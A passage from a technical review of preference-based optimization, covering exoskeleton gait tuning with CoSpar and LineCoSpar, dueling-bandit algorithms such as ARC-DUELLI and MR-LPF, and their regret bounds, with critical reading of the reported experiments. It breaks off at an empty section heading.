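Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits while CoSpar adjusted only step length. One of them repeated the procedure with step length and step duration adjusted together, and again with step length and step width. After each run, the user walked with the gaits with the highest, middling and lowest estimated utility, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All five rankings matched the estimates, which would happen by chance about once in 7,800 attempts. The test shows that CoSpar's estimates separated good gaits from bad ones, but not that CoSpar had found the best gait.

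### Why the settings go on a grid

CoSpar used 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm, about 7 mm apart. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) justify such a grid in *POLAR* on the grounds that people cannot easily feel very small changes and that a finite list makes the computation manageable. The learner can store one utility per gait and find the maximum of a sampled utility function by checking each gait.

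The first reason applies to one setting at a time. Changes too small to feel individually may be noticeable when several settings change together. The second reason fails as the number of settings grows, because m values for each of d settings give m^d gaits, and the covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of gaits. The table assumes ten values per setting and eight bytes per entry.

| Settings | Gaits | Entries in the matrix | Memory |
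|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10⁴ | 80 kB |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 8 MB |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | 800 MB |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 80 GB |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 8 TB |

The standard way to invert a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its width, or about 10¹⁸ operations for six settings. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues found in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) that CoSpar was inconveniently slow with four settings and unusable with five or more.

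### Searching one line at a time

Their replacement, LineCoSpar, never computes the utilities of the whole grid. Each trial has five steps:

1. Draw a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated utility, and place m evenly spaced points on it.
2. Add every gait that the user has tried or suggested.
3. Compute the posterior for these points only.
4. Draw a utility function from it, and have the user walk with the gait that scores highest.
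5. Record the user's comparison with the previous gait and any suggestion.

By trial t there are at most m + 2(t − 1) points, regardless of the number of settings. With ten points on the line, there are at most 68 points at trial 30, so the matrix has at most 4,624 entries instead of 10¹². The random lines also don't have to follow a fixed grid, so the search can reach values between grid points.

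LineCoSpar also replaces Φ with the logistic curve, which makes the likelihood a Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable noise level. Tucker and colleagues found that this worked better and attribute the improvement to the curve's heavier tails. If the utility gap is four times the noise, the probability of a wrong answer is about 1 in 32,000 under the probit formula and about 1 in 900 under a logistic curve of similar steepness, so a single wrong answer distorts the estimates less with the logistic curve.

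In simulations, LineCoSpar found good outcomes faster than CoSpar on a standard test function with three inputs, and it also worked on one with six. To estimate how many trials a person would need, the researchers ran it on 100 random functions of six settings, and it reached high values after about 20 trials. But the formula printed for these functions is linear, so the best outcome is always at a corner of the range, which is unlikely to be true of a real person's comfort.

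### Thirty gaits per person

Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton then tested LineCoSpar on step length, duration, width and height and on two pelvis angles. Each tried 30 gaits in about an hour, giving at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. The researchers then had each volunteer compare the gait with the highest estimated utility against four random ones, without telling them they were doing so. Four volunteers preferred it every time, one three times and one only once, a total of 20 out of 24 comparisons.

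Beating a random gait is a weak test. If someone tried 30 random gaits and correctly remembered the best, that gait would beat a new random one 30 times out of 31, or 97% of the time. LineCoSpar's gaits won 83% of the time. Real users make mistakes and forget, so random search would not do that well in practice, but the trial had no control group, so we can't tell whether choosing the gaits carefully helped.

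The results do support tuning the device for each person. One volunteer's preferred step was 8 cm long and another's almost 18 cm. Tucker and colleagues also checked whether two physical measures of stability could predict the preferences. One, which favours dynamic walking, predicted all of one volunteer's preferences but only 12.5% of another's. The opposite measure predicted all of the second volunteer's preferences. They write that the dynamic measure captured the preferences of five of the six people, but according to their figures it predicted only 50% of the preferences of one of those five and 37.5% of another's.

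The POLAR toolbox combined these algorithms in 2022 and added ratings of single gaits. It models the ratings with thresholds, much as Afsharrad and colleagues model graded comparisons. Tucker and colleagues recommend treating comparisons as the most reliable kind of feedback, suggestions as less reliable and ratings as the least. A user who suggests a faster gait, for example, may then dislike it. POLAR can also learn a user's preferences across a wider range of gaits, instead of only searching for the best one, while avoiding gaits that the user would probably find unpleasant. Researchers used early versions of POLAR to tune two-legged and four-legged robots and a powered prosthesis.

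### Choosing which two outcomes to compare

Thompson sampling does not calculate how useful an answer would be. The knowledge gradient does: for each possible pair, it considers both answers, updates the model for each, and averages the highest expected utility that results. If p is the probability that x₁ wins, the value of comparing x₁ with x₂ is

p · max over x of E[f(x) | x₁ wins] + (1 − p) · max over x of E[f(x) | x₂ wins].

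In the step-length example, comparing 10 cm with 17 cm raises the highest expected utility from 0 to about 0.45, whichever length wins. Comparing 10 cm with 11 cm raises it to only about 0.15, because the answer is nearly random. If 11 cm wins, expected utility peaks at about 13.5 cm, because the win is evidence that longer steps are better.

Researchers had assumed that the updated averages required approximation, because the posterior after a comparison is not normal. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, showed that they have an exact formula. Preferring x₁ to x₂ is the same event as f(x₁) − f(x₂) plus normal noise being positive, and the mean of a normal variable under such a condition is known. With noise of standard deviation 1, and D = f(x₁) − f(x₂), the expected utility of any x increases by

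(φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) · Cov(f(x), D) / √(Var(D) + 1), where τ = E[D] / √(Var(D) + 1)

and φ is the normal density. This formula also gives the figures of 0.44 and 0.38 above. The calculation is exact only for the next answer, because the model of all the earlier answers is still an approximation.

Wu and Gardner tested the knowledge gradient on six functions with two to seven inputs, using 100 chosen comparisons and averaging over 20 runs. It did best on five of the six functions when 10% of comparisons among the best outcomes were wrong, and it remained competitive when 30% were wrong. On a two-input function with error-free answers, it finished slightly further from the optimum (a shortfall of 0.0191) than EUBO (0.0182), a rival method that picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. The knowledge gradient was computed with a model of noisy answers, so it avoided comparing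 similar outcomes, even though those comparisons would have been reliable.

A similar calculation can determine whether to ask at all. In Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh's *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot asks a person to choose between two actions only if the expected benefit of the answer exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, this produced better driving with fewer questions than asking at random or whenever the robot was uncertain.

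### Local search with up to 102 settings

With dozens of settings, even an efficient global search spends most of its trials in poor regions. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, keep the Gaussian process but search mainly near the best outcome so far. They describe three methods:

- TuRPBO searches inside a box around the current best outcome. The box doubles in width after a run of wins against that outcome and halves after a run of losses. If it becomes too small, the search restarts.
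- GIPBO makes one comparison per setting near the current point, estimates the direction in which utility rises fastest, and takes a step that way.
- PrefSQP also estimates how the slope changes, which helps it decide where to step.

The tests used a simulated judge, with noise equal to a tenth of the range of utilities. The local methods did best on functions with many settings and sharp peaks, but on smooth functions they could get stuck and do worse than global search. The largest tests tuned the controllers of simulated walking robots, starting from the best of several random controllers. With 102 settings, TuRPBO reached an average score of 275, compared with 122 for EUBO and 113 for random search. With 33 settings, it scored 768, compared with 629 for EUBO, but scores varied by about 300 between runs. Without this starting point, the gradient-based methods did worse than random search,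 and TuRPBO was no better than random search on the robot with 33 settings.

The number of trials is a bigger obstacle for human users. The robot with 102 settings needed 1,530 trials, including the initial random ones. At the exoskeleton study's pace of 30 gaits an hour, that would take 51 hours. Menn and colleagues have not yet tested the methods with people.

### Recording trials that fail

Some settings make a robot fall over, which wastes time and damages equipment. An ordinary comparison records only that the crashed trial lost to one other trial. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) describes CrashPBO, which records each crashed trial as worse than every successful one. This lowers the estimated utility of similar settings. Users can also report a crash when they strongly dislike a result.

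In simulations where about half of all settings crashed and the user compared each new trial with the best so far, the method reduced the share of crashed trials from 30% to 11% and slightly improved the final result. The benefit was smaller when the user compared two new outcomes each time, with a crash rate of 18% without the extra feedback and 12% with it.

In the simulations, comparing each outcome with the best so far also worked better than comparing it with the last one, which is what the exoskeleton users did. But the user must remember the best outcome well or try it again. When a user tuned a small one-wheeled robot, some trials were used to repeat the best settings, and only 15 of 20 led to a decision.

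On a motorised pendulum with three settings, 4 of 20 attempts to swing it upright failed with CrashPBO, 8 with plain EUBO and 9 with random settings. With an added weight, 6, 8 and 12 attempts failed. These are single runs, and luck affected the results. One of the shared starting settings failed in the CrashPBO run but worked in the EUBO run. CrashPBO would treat such a setting as worse than every success, even if it usually works. Three people each tuned a quadcopter's backflip over 15 trials and ended up with different flips, one small, one round and one fast. Each had two or three crashes, so although the feedback reduces failures, it does not guarantee safety.

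### The computing costs that remain

Avoiding the full grid removes the largest part of the computation, but the learner still has to refit the model after every answer. With numerical ratings and normally distributed noise, the model's uncertainty depends only on which outcomes the user has rated, so the learner can work out in advance how much a question would reduce it. With comparisons, the uncertainty also depends on the answers, so GIPBO refits the model twice for every question it considers, once for each possible answer. The table shows average computing times in seconds from Menn and colleagues for runs with ten trials per setting. "GIPBO, random" picks its nearby questions at random.

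| Settings | EUBO | TuRPBO | PrefSQP | GIPBO | GIPBO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 | 46 | 22 | 245 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 171 | 143 | 66 | 2,453 | 4.8 |
| 32 | 707 | 520 | 553 | 15,556 | 12 |
| 64 | 4,921 | 3,162 | 2,918 | Not run | 34 |

For 64 settings, TuRPBO takes about five seconds per trial, which is short compared with a two-minute walk.

Computing time also grows with the number of comparisons, because each new outcome adds a row to the matrix. CrashPBO adds comparisons even faster. For example, 16 successes and 4 crashes produce 64 extra comparisons. Wu and Gardner limit computing time by summarising the data with at most 200 points.

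Searching for a good question takes a lot of computation too, because a pair of gaits with six settings each has 12 numbers to choose. The exact knowledge gradient also searches for the best outcome after each possible answer, which brings the total to 24. A grid would not help, since a grid of a million gaits has about 500 billion pairs. The local methods usually fix one side of the comparison, and Myers and colleagues score only a random sample of pairs when actions are continuous. Other algorithms divide the space more finely only where utilities look high.

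### Replacing the Gaussian process with a neural network

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) argue that Gaussian processes cannot scale to language models because computing time grows cubically and regret bounds for smooth utilities worsen quickly as settings are added. In their test on a function with ten inputs, the Gaussian-process method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons.

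That failure probably came more from their software than from Gaussian processes themselves. The comparisons involve at most 1,300 outcomes, whose covariance matrix would take about 14 MB, and the computer had 13 GB of memory. Menn and colleagues later ran EUBO on 102 settings with more than 1,000 comparisons. The objection is much stronger for language models. A million comparisons, roughly the scale of the Llama 2 data, can involve two million responses, and the full matrix would have 4 × 10¹² entries. Responses also can't be described by a short list of settings that a kernel could use to measure similarity.

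Cercola and colleagues instead use a neural reward model and apply the Laplace approximation only to its last layer, which has about 512 parameters. The covariance matrix has about 262,000 entries, however many comparisons there are. The model is still mathematically a Gaussian process, but the network's features determine which responses count as similar. The method ignores uncertainty about those features, so it may be overconfident about unfamiliar responses.

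The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm chooses two of them to compare. It draws a reward function from the approximate distribution and picks the response with the highest reward under that function. It then picks the second response by combining two scores, one for how strong that response seems and one for how uncertain the result of the comparison would be. A weight α between 0 and 1 balances the two scores, and at α = 1 only strength counts.

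Cercola and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model in place of human judges. After 1,400 comparisons, the trained reward model predicted 59.7% of the judge's preferences with the best α, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were random. After 3,500 comparisons, it predicted 63.5% with the best α and 54.9% with random pairs. Every value of α they tried beat random pairs in both tests, but the best value changed from 0.5 to 1, and the larger test was a single run. The model trained on random pairs also did slightly worse with more data, which suggests that chance had a large effect. They did not test whether training on the reward model improved the language model's responses.

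## Dividing a continuous space when nearby outcomes have similar rewards

CoSpar's Gaussian process assumes a particular pattern of correlations between the utilities of different gaits. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, assume only that the rewards of two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between them. Their algorithm, ARC-DUELLI, divides the space into cubes, compares the cubes through duels, and keeps subdividing those that may contain the best outcome.

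An outcome here is a list of d settings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two outcomes is the largest difference in any one setting. Mathematicians call the assumption a Lipschitz condition:

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ distance between x and y.

If no setting changes by more than 0.1, the reward changes by at most 0.1. Across the whole space, rewards differ by at most 1. This condition allows several peaks, ridges and flat areas, but the designer must know how fast the reward can change. If the reward can change by up to three times the distance between outcomes, the algorithm needs a more cautious rule for discarding cubes.

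### Why win rates from different regions are not comparable

With ratings, a learner can average the ratings in each region and drop the regions with low averages. Win rates are harder to compare because they also depend on the opponent. Suppose outcome A has a reward of 0.5 and outcome B has a reward of 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 60% of its duels against an opponent with a reward of 0.1, while B wins 48% against an opponent with a reward of 0.9. If both face an opponent with a reward of 0.5, A wins 50% and B wins 57%, so the win rates rank them correctly.

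Comparing options through a common opponent ranks them correctly only if one hidden reward explains all the preferences. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) reprints win rates, used earlier in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, for six ranking functions from a working search engine. Function D beats function E in 54% of their direct comparisons. But against function C, E wins 49% of the time and D only 46%, so a learner that used C as the common opponent would prefer E. The gaps are a few percentage points, and sampling error may explain some of them.

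### One reference outcome per round

ARC-DUELLI picks one reference outcome for each round and duels everything else against it. The first reference is random. Round m works as follows:

1. Start with the whole space as a single cube of width 1.
2. Draw n random outcomes from the cube and duel each against the reference, where n = 16 log(T/δ) / width². T is the total number of duels available and δ sets the allowed probability of failure.
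3. Give the cube a score, which is the share of these duels that its outcomes won, minus ½.
4. If the score is more than 2(1 + Γ) × width below a benchmark from the previous round, discard the cube. Otherwise, split it into 2^d cubes of half the width and return to step 2 for each. (Γ describes the judge and is defined below.)
5. Stop splitting at width 1/2^(m−1), and find the cube of that width with the highest score.
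6. Choose one of the outcomes sampled from that cube as the next reference. Duel n more outcomes from the cube against it, and use their score as the next benchmark.

Each round can therefore go one level deeper than the last. After the final round, the algorithm plays the final reference against itself for the remaining duels.

The rule in step 4 allows for two kinds of error. With high probability, sampling error changes a score by at most the cube's width. Differences between outcomes within the cube add at most Γ × width. The rule includes a factor of 2 because both errors can affect the cube's score and the benchmark. Sharma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never discards the cube that contains the best outcome.

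Changing the reference keeps regret down, because the reference takes part in every duel and a poor one would add regret each time. The algorithm also needs very little memory, since it stores only the current cube, the best cube so far and a few counts. However, each round must start again from the whole space.

### Assumptions about the judge

A link function ρ turns a reward gap into a probability of winning. Sharma and colleagues assume that ρ(0) = ½, that swapping the two outcomes swaps their probabilities, and that for any two reward gaps a > b between −1 and 1,

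λ(a − b) ≤ ρ(a) − ρ(b) ≤ Γ(a − b), with λ > 0.

| Link | Smallest slope λ | Largest slope Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| Probit | 0.242 | 0.399 |
| Linear: ρ(a) = (1 + a)/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The upper limit ensures that nearby outcomes have similar win rates. Under the lower limit, any difference in reward must produce some difference in win rate, which rules out a judge who cannot perceive small differences at all. Under Bradley–Terry, λ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards widens.

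The algorithm needs Γ as an input. If the designer sets Γ too low, the algorithm may discard the best cube, and if the designer sets it too high, the algorithm keeps bad cubes for longer.

### Zooming dimension

How hard the problem is depends on how many outcomes are nearly as good as the best. For any ε, take the outcomes that the best one would beat with probability at most ½ + ε. The zooming dimension is the number d_z for which about ε^(−d_z) small regions of radius ε are enough to cover them. It is never more than the number of settings and is often less. Sharma and colleagues give values for several test rewards with two settings:

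| Shape of the reward near its maximum | Zooming dimension |
|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to distance from one point | 0 |
| Falls with the square of distance from one point | 1 |
| Falls with the cube of distance from one point | 4/3 |
| A ring of equally good outcomes | 1 |
| A square of equally good outcomes | 2 |

Suppose, for example, that the reward depends on two settings and has a quadratic peak. Outcomes with rewards within ε of the best lie within a distance of roughly √ε of the peak, so they fill an area of roughly ε. A region of radius ε has an area of roughly ε², so covering these outcomes takes about 1/ε such regions. By the same reasoning, a quadratic peak with d settings has a zooming dimension of d/2.

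### How regret grows

Sharma and colleagues use the usual duelling regret, except that they add the best outcome's advantages over the two contestants instead of averaging them. They prove that total regret after T duels is at most about

T^((d_z + 1)/(d_z + 2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent comes from balancing two costs. To reach accuracy ε, the algorithm must test about ε^(−d_z) cubes, with about 1/ε² duels each and a regret of about ε per duel, for a total of ε^(−(d_z + 1)). It then plays an outcome within about ε of the best, which costs up to εT. The two costs are equal when ε = T^(−1/(d_z + 2)).

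This ε is also the average regret per duel, so halving it takes 2^(d_z + 2) times as many duels.

| Zooming dimension | Regret grows as | Value for a million duels | Increase in duels to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 4 times |
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 8 times |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 5 | T^(6/7) | 139,000 | 128 times |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the worst possible choices would give a total regret of only about 462,000 over a million duels, so the guarantee is weak when the zooming dimension is 5.

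For linear links, no algorithm can achieve a better exponent. The proof turns any duelling algorithm into one that learns from ratings of 0 or 1. For each comparison the duelling algorithm makes, the new algorithm gets one rating of each outcome, declares the higher-rated one the winner, and flips a coin if they tie. Each outcome then wins with exactly the probability that the linear link requires, and the new algorithm's regret is exactly twice the duelling regret. A duelling algorithm with a better exponent would therefore beat the known lower bound on regret for learning from ratings. Ailon and colleagues had already described this reduction in 2014, calling it an easy exercise.

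The restriction to linear links probably comes from the proof more than from the problem itself. Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, used the same idea for the probit link by comparing two ratings with normally distributed noise.

Sharma and colleagues present ARC-DUELLI as the first algorithm for this setting, but earlier work comes close to the same rate. Ailon and colleagues' Doubler algorithm works in periods that double in length. It draws one side of each duel at random from its choices in the previous period, so the mix of opponents stays fixed within each period. A ratings algorithm chooses the other side and treats a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Ailon and colleagues proved that, for linear links, Doubler's regret grows at the same rate as the ratings algorithm's whenever that rate is a power of T, even in infinite spaces. Combining Doubler with an existing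 zooming algorithm for ratings would therefore give the rate above. The argument appears to extend to Bradley–Terry and probit links, because the win rate against a fixed mix of opponents still rises with reward. ARC-DUELLI has a clearer advantage in memory, because Doubler may have to store every choice from the previous period.

### Large constants

ARC-DUELLI's constants are large, so the table of growth rates does not predict how it would behave with a million duels. Under Bradley–Terry, the algorithm discards a cube only if its score is more than 2.5 × width below the benchmark. Win rates against the same reference can differ by at most 0.25, because rewards differ by at most 1 and the link's slope is at most ¼. The algorithm therefore cannot discard any cube wider than 0.1, and the first width below that is 1/16. With two settings, it needs roughly 20 million duels to reach that width,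 so after a million duels it would still be testing every cube of width 1/8.

The main experiment used 100 million duels, two settings and a simulated Bradley–Terry judge. The best outcome was at (0.3, 0.1), and the first reference was deliberately poor, at (0.9, 0.9). In 50 runs, the references moved close to the best outcome. The researchers also ran Interleaved Filter, an older algorithm for a finite list of arms, on a uniform grid, and its regret was much higher.

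These results are hard to reconcile with the stated constants. The reward in this experiment varies by about 0.6, so scores differ by at most about 0.15, which is below the threshold of 0.156 for a cube of width 1/16. Testing all the cubes of half that width would take about 300 million duels. The algorithm would therefore have sampled the whole square evenly for almost the entire run, and regret would have grown nearly in proportion to T. Sharma and colleagues report slower growth, so they may have used smaller constants in the experiments.

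The baseline is also weak. In simulations by Ailon and colleagues, Sparring, in which two ratings algorithms each choose one side of the duel, beat Interleaved Filter in every scenario. Sharma and colleagues did not test Sparring or Doubler. In further tests, ARC-DUELLI's references also approached the best outcomes with other reward shapes and five different links. With three or four settings it completed fewer rounds, because the number of cubes grows quickly with the number of settings. Answering 100 million duels at three seconds each would take a person nearly ten years without a break.

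### Concave rewards and noisy gradients

Earlier work on continuous duels assumed that the reward is concave, or equivalently that a cost is convex. A concave reward has no local maximum below the global one, so a learner that keeps moving toward higher reward eventually approaches the best outcome without having to compare distant regions.

*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) introduced a simple method of this kind. The learner compares its current outcome with one a short distance away in a random direction. If the new outcome wins, the learner takes a step in that direction. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Suppose the outcome is a single number w with reward −w², and the learner is at w = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a trial at 0.8 wins 59% of the time and a trial at 1.2 wins 39% of the time, so on average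 the learner moves towards the best value, 0.

A single answer contains little information about the reward's slope. Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, compare two outcomes at distance δ on either side of the current one, in a random direction u, and convert the answer into an estimate of the gradient. The estimate points along u or in the opposite direction, and its length is always d/(2γδ). Here d is the number of settings, and γ is the slope of the judge's average answer as a function of the reward gap, measured at a gap of zero, with answers coded as +1 and −1. For Bradley–Terry, γ = ½. With six settings and δ = 0.1, every estimate has length 60, even if the true gradient has length 1 or less. Only the average over many answers is close to the gradient. A larger δ makes the estimates shorter but their average less accurate, because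 the reward's slope may change between the two outcomes.

Yue and Joachims proved that regret grows at most as T^(3/4) for a strictly concave reward. Their bound grows only as √d with the number of settings, d, whereas in the Lipschitz case the zooming dimension is in the exponent of T. Kumagai reduced the rate to √(T log T), times a factor that grows with d, by also assuming that the reward curves downwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere (strong concavity) and that its slope changes gradually (smoothness). He also proved a lower bound on regret that almost matches this rate.

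The difference can be large. A smooth, strongly concave reward with six settings has a quadratic peak, so its zooming dimension is 3 if the peak is inside the space. For a million duels, ARC-DUELLI's rate then gives a regret of about 63,000, compared with about 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Problems with many settings can still be hard when the reward is concave. In Yue and Joachims' simulations with 50 settings, the average regret per duel was between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the reward function, even with the best step size they tried. Choosing at random would have given about 1.

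Later work relaxed the assumptions about the judge and the objective. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) allows links that are flat at zero, so that the judge's advantage over guessing shrinks as the pth power of the reward gap. Its algorithm finds an outcome within ε of the best using about ε^(−4p) duels for smooth concave rewards, and about ε^(−2p) if the reward is also strongly concave. Halving ε multiplies these bounds by 16 and 4 under Bradley–Terry, where p = 1, and by 4,096 and 64 when p = 3. ARC-DUELLI's assumptions exclude p = 3 because the link's slope would be zero at a reward gap of zero. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023) describes an earlier method for a judge who never errs, in which each answer determines only the direction of the next step.

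Lu and colleagues let the reward change from one duel to the next, as it might if a user's tastes drift. Regret against the best fixed outcome grows as T^(3/4) for concave rewards, T^(2/3) if they are also smooth or strongly concave, and √T if they are both, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

Concavity is often implausible for human preferences, because it requires a blend of two outcomes to have at least the average of their rewards. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally would have to like a half-and-half mixture at least as much. A person might also find both short, quick steps and long, slow steps comfortable but dislike the gait halfway between. Saha and colleagues call Kumagai's conditions "often impractical" for real preferences, although their own method needs a smooth concave reward.

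Local search can still work when the reward is not concave. Yue and Joachims also tested their method on web search data, where it adjusted the weights of 367 features used to rank documents. Simulated users preferred rankings that placed relevant documents higher. This reward is not concave, because a small change in the weights has no effect until two documents swap places. In most runs, the final rankings were still better than the average over the run.

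A reward with two separate peaks is more of a problem, because a learner that takes small uphill steps would probably stay on whichever peak it reached first. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the reward had a peak of 1 near one corner of the square and another of 0.97 near the opposite corner. ARC-DUELLI's references moved towards the higher peak.

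## Smooth utilities: when comparisons are as informative as ratings

A reward that satisfies a Lipschitz condition can still have sharp corners, so a duel gives the learner information only about nearby outcomes. If the reward is smooth, the same duel gives information about a wider area. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that for smooth rewards, a learner can find a nearly best outcome with about as many duels as it would need numerical ratings. This result ignores constant and logarithmic factors, and the constants can be enormous when rewards vary widely.

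### Functions built from a kernel

CoSpar used a kernel to describe the correlations in a random utility function. Kayal and colleagues treat the utility as fixed. They assume that it is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on different outcomes, or a limit of such sums:

f(x) = a₁·k(x, x₁) + a₂·k(x, x₂) + …

The squared norm of f is the sum of aᵢ·aⱼ·k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j, and the learner knows an upper bound B on the norm. If k(x, x) = 1 for every outcome, this implies that

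|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ B · √(2 − 2k(x, x')).

With B = 1 and CoSpar's kernel for step length, the utilities of step lengths 1 cm apart can differ by at most 0.33, and those 7 cm apart by at most 1.37.

The norm also limits how sharply the function can bend, and the kernel determines how strict this limit is. CoSpar's kernel, the squared exponential, allows only infinitely smooth functions. Matérn kernels have an adjustable smoothness ν. With d settings, a bounded norm roughly limits the function's derivatives up to order ν + d/2, which is three for one setting and ν = 2.5. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes earlier work that matched the functions of a Matérn kernel to Besov spaces, a standard way to classify functions by smoothness.

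### Information gain

Information gain is the most that T observations can reveal about the utility. For ratings with noise of variance λ, it is

γ_T = ½ · max log det(I + K/λ),

where K is the table of kernel values between the T chosen outcomes and the maximum is over all ways of choosing them. With λ = 1, one rating gives 0.35. A second rating raises the total to 0.69 if it is of an unrelated outcome, but only to 0.55 if it repeats the first.

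For duels, the formula needs a kernel that compares pairs of outcomes. The similarity of the duels (x, x') and (y, y') is k(x, y) + k(x', y') − k(x, y') − k(x', y). Under this kernel, a duel between an outcome and itself adds no information. Kayal and colleagues note that information gain grows at the same rate for duels as for ratings.

The smoother the functions, the sooner new observations become predictable from old ones. *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) lists the known growth rates of γ_T. For the squared exponential kernel, γ_T grows only as a power of log T. For a Matérn kernel, it grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)), where d is the number of input dimensions. With ν = 2.5 and a million observations, the Matérn rate gives about 10 for one dimension and 10,000 for ten, ignoring constants.

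### From looser bounds to √(γ_T·T)

Two algorithms from 2024 address the same problem. Xu and colleagues' POP-BO compares each new outcome with one from the previous duel, and its regret grows at most as (γ_T·T)^(3/4). Pásztor and colleagues' MaxMinLCB chooses the two outcomes as if they were moves in a game, and its regret grows at most as κ²·γ_T·√T, where κ is again the reciprocal of the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. For Matérn kernels with many settings, both bounds can grow faster than T, in which case they guarantee nothing.

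Kayal and colleagues' algorithm, MR-LPF, works in rounds and gradually discards outcomes:

1. Give the first round √T duels. Give each later round √(N·T) duels, where N is the size of the round before, until all T are used.
2. Within a round, keep choosing the two remaining outcomes whose difference in utility is most uncertain, and ask the judge to compare them.
3. At the end of the round, fit a utility function to that round's answers by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the norm.
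4. Discard an outcome if, against some other remaining outcome, even the upper confidence limit on its probability of winning is below ½.

With a million duels in total, the five rounds have about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000, 422,000 and 368,000. As in Kong and Yang's method, the uncertainty depends on which pairs the learner has chosen but not on the judge's answers, so the judge could answer a whole round in one batch.

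This independence is the main reason for the better bound. When earlier answers influence the choice of pairs, as in POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, the known confidence intervals are wider by a factor of about √γ_T. MR-LPF avoids this factor by fitting each round separately.

The rest of the proof resembles Kong and Yang's. Information gain limits the sum of the squared uncertainties of the N pairs in a round to about γ_T, so by the same averaging argument no remaining pair ends the round with an uncertainty above about √(γ_T/N). Every outcome that survives the round therefore loses to the best one with probability at most ½ plus a multiple of √(γ_T/N). Multiplying this excess over ½ by the √(N·T) duels in the next round gives a regret of about √(γ_T·T), whatever N is. The number of rounds grows only as log log T, so the total regret is of the same order.

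The first round also removes κ from the main term. If that round is long enough, the win probability between any two remaining outcomes is between ¼ and ¾. The slope of σ is then at least 3/16, so the proof can use 6 in place of κ from then on.

### An example with ν = 2.5

For a Matérn kernel, the √(γ_T·T) bound on total regret gives a bound on average regret per duel that falls as T^(−ν/(2ν+d)). Halving that bound takes 2^(2+d/ν) times as many duels. The table compares the exponents of T in the three bounds on total regret for ν = 2.5. A bound with an exponent of 1 or more does not guarantee that average regret shrinks as T grows.

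| Settings | POP-BO | MaxMinLCB | MR-LPF | Increase in duels to halve MR-LPF's average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 7 times |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 16 times |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 64 times |

At these rates, a learner that has completed 1,000 duels would need about 147,000 in total to become eight times as accurate with one setting, and about 262 million with ten. With ten settings and greater smoothness (ν = 10), halving the regret takes only eight times as many duels. Under the Lipschitz bound, the same halving takes 128 times as many if the reward has a quadratic peak, and up to 4,096 times as many if it does not.

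### Whether ratings could do better

MR-LPF needs about 1/ε^(2+d/ν) duels to find an outcome that the best one beats with probability at most ½ + ε. Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that learning from ratings with normally distributed noise takes at least this many observations, up to logarithmic factors. Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed is of the same order for comparisons and ratings.

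They call the match informal because ratings and comparisons have different kinds of noise. A learner with ratings can simulate a comparison by obtaining a rating for each outcome and picking the higher-rated one, but this produces Bradley–Terry probabilities only if the rating noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument that is exact, but only for linear links.

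A more recent proof by Ma and Scarlett probably closes the gap. They show that for any non-constant continuous kernel on a compact set, regret from ratings must grow at least as fast as √(γ_T·T/log T). For Matérn kernels, they also remove the log T factor. They construct many possible utility functions, each with a low peak in a different place, and show that T ratings are too few to reliably distinguish a randomly chosen one from a function that is zero everywhere.

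Neither paper applies this argument to duels, but its main step appears to work for them too. If the utility is zero everywhere, both answers to a duel are equally likely. For a duel between x and x', the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer distributions under zero utility and under an alternative utility f is at most (f(x) − f(x'))²/8. Averaged over the constructed functions, this is no more than the proof's bound for one rating with a noise standard deviation of 1, so the same lower bound should hold for Bradley–Terry duels.

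### What the comparison leaves out

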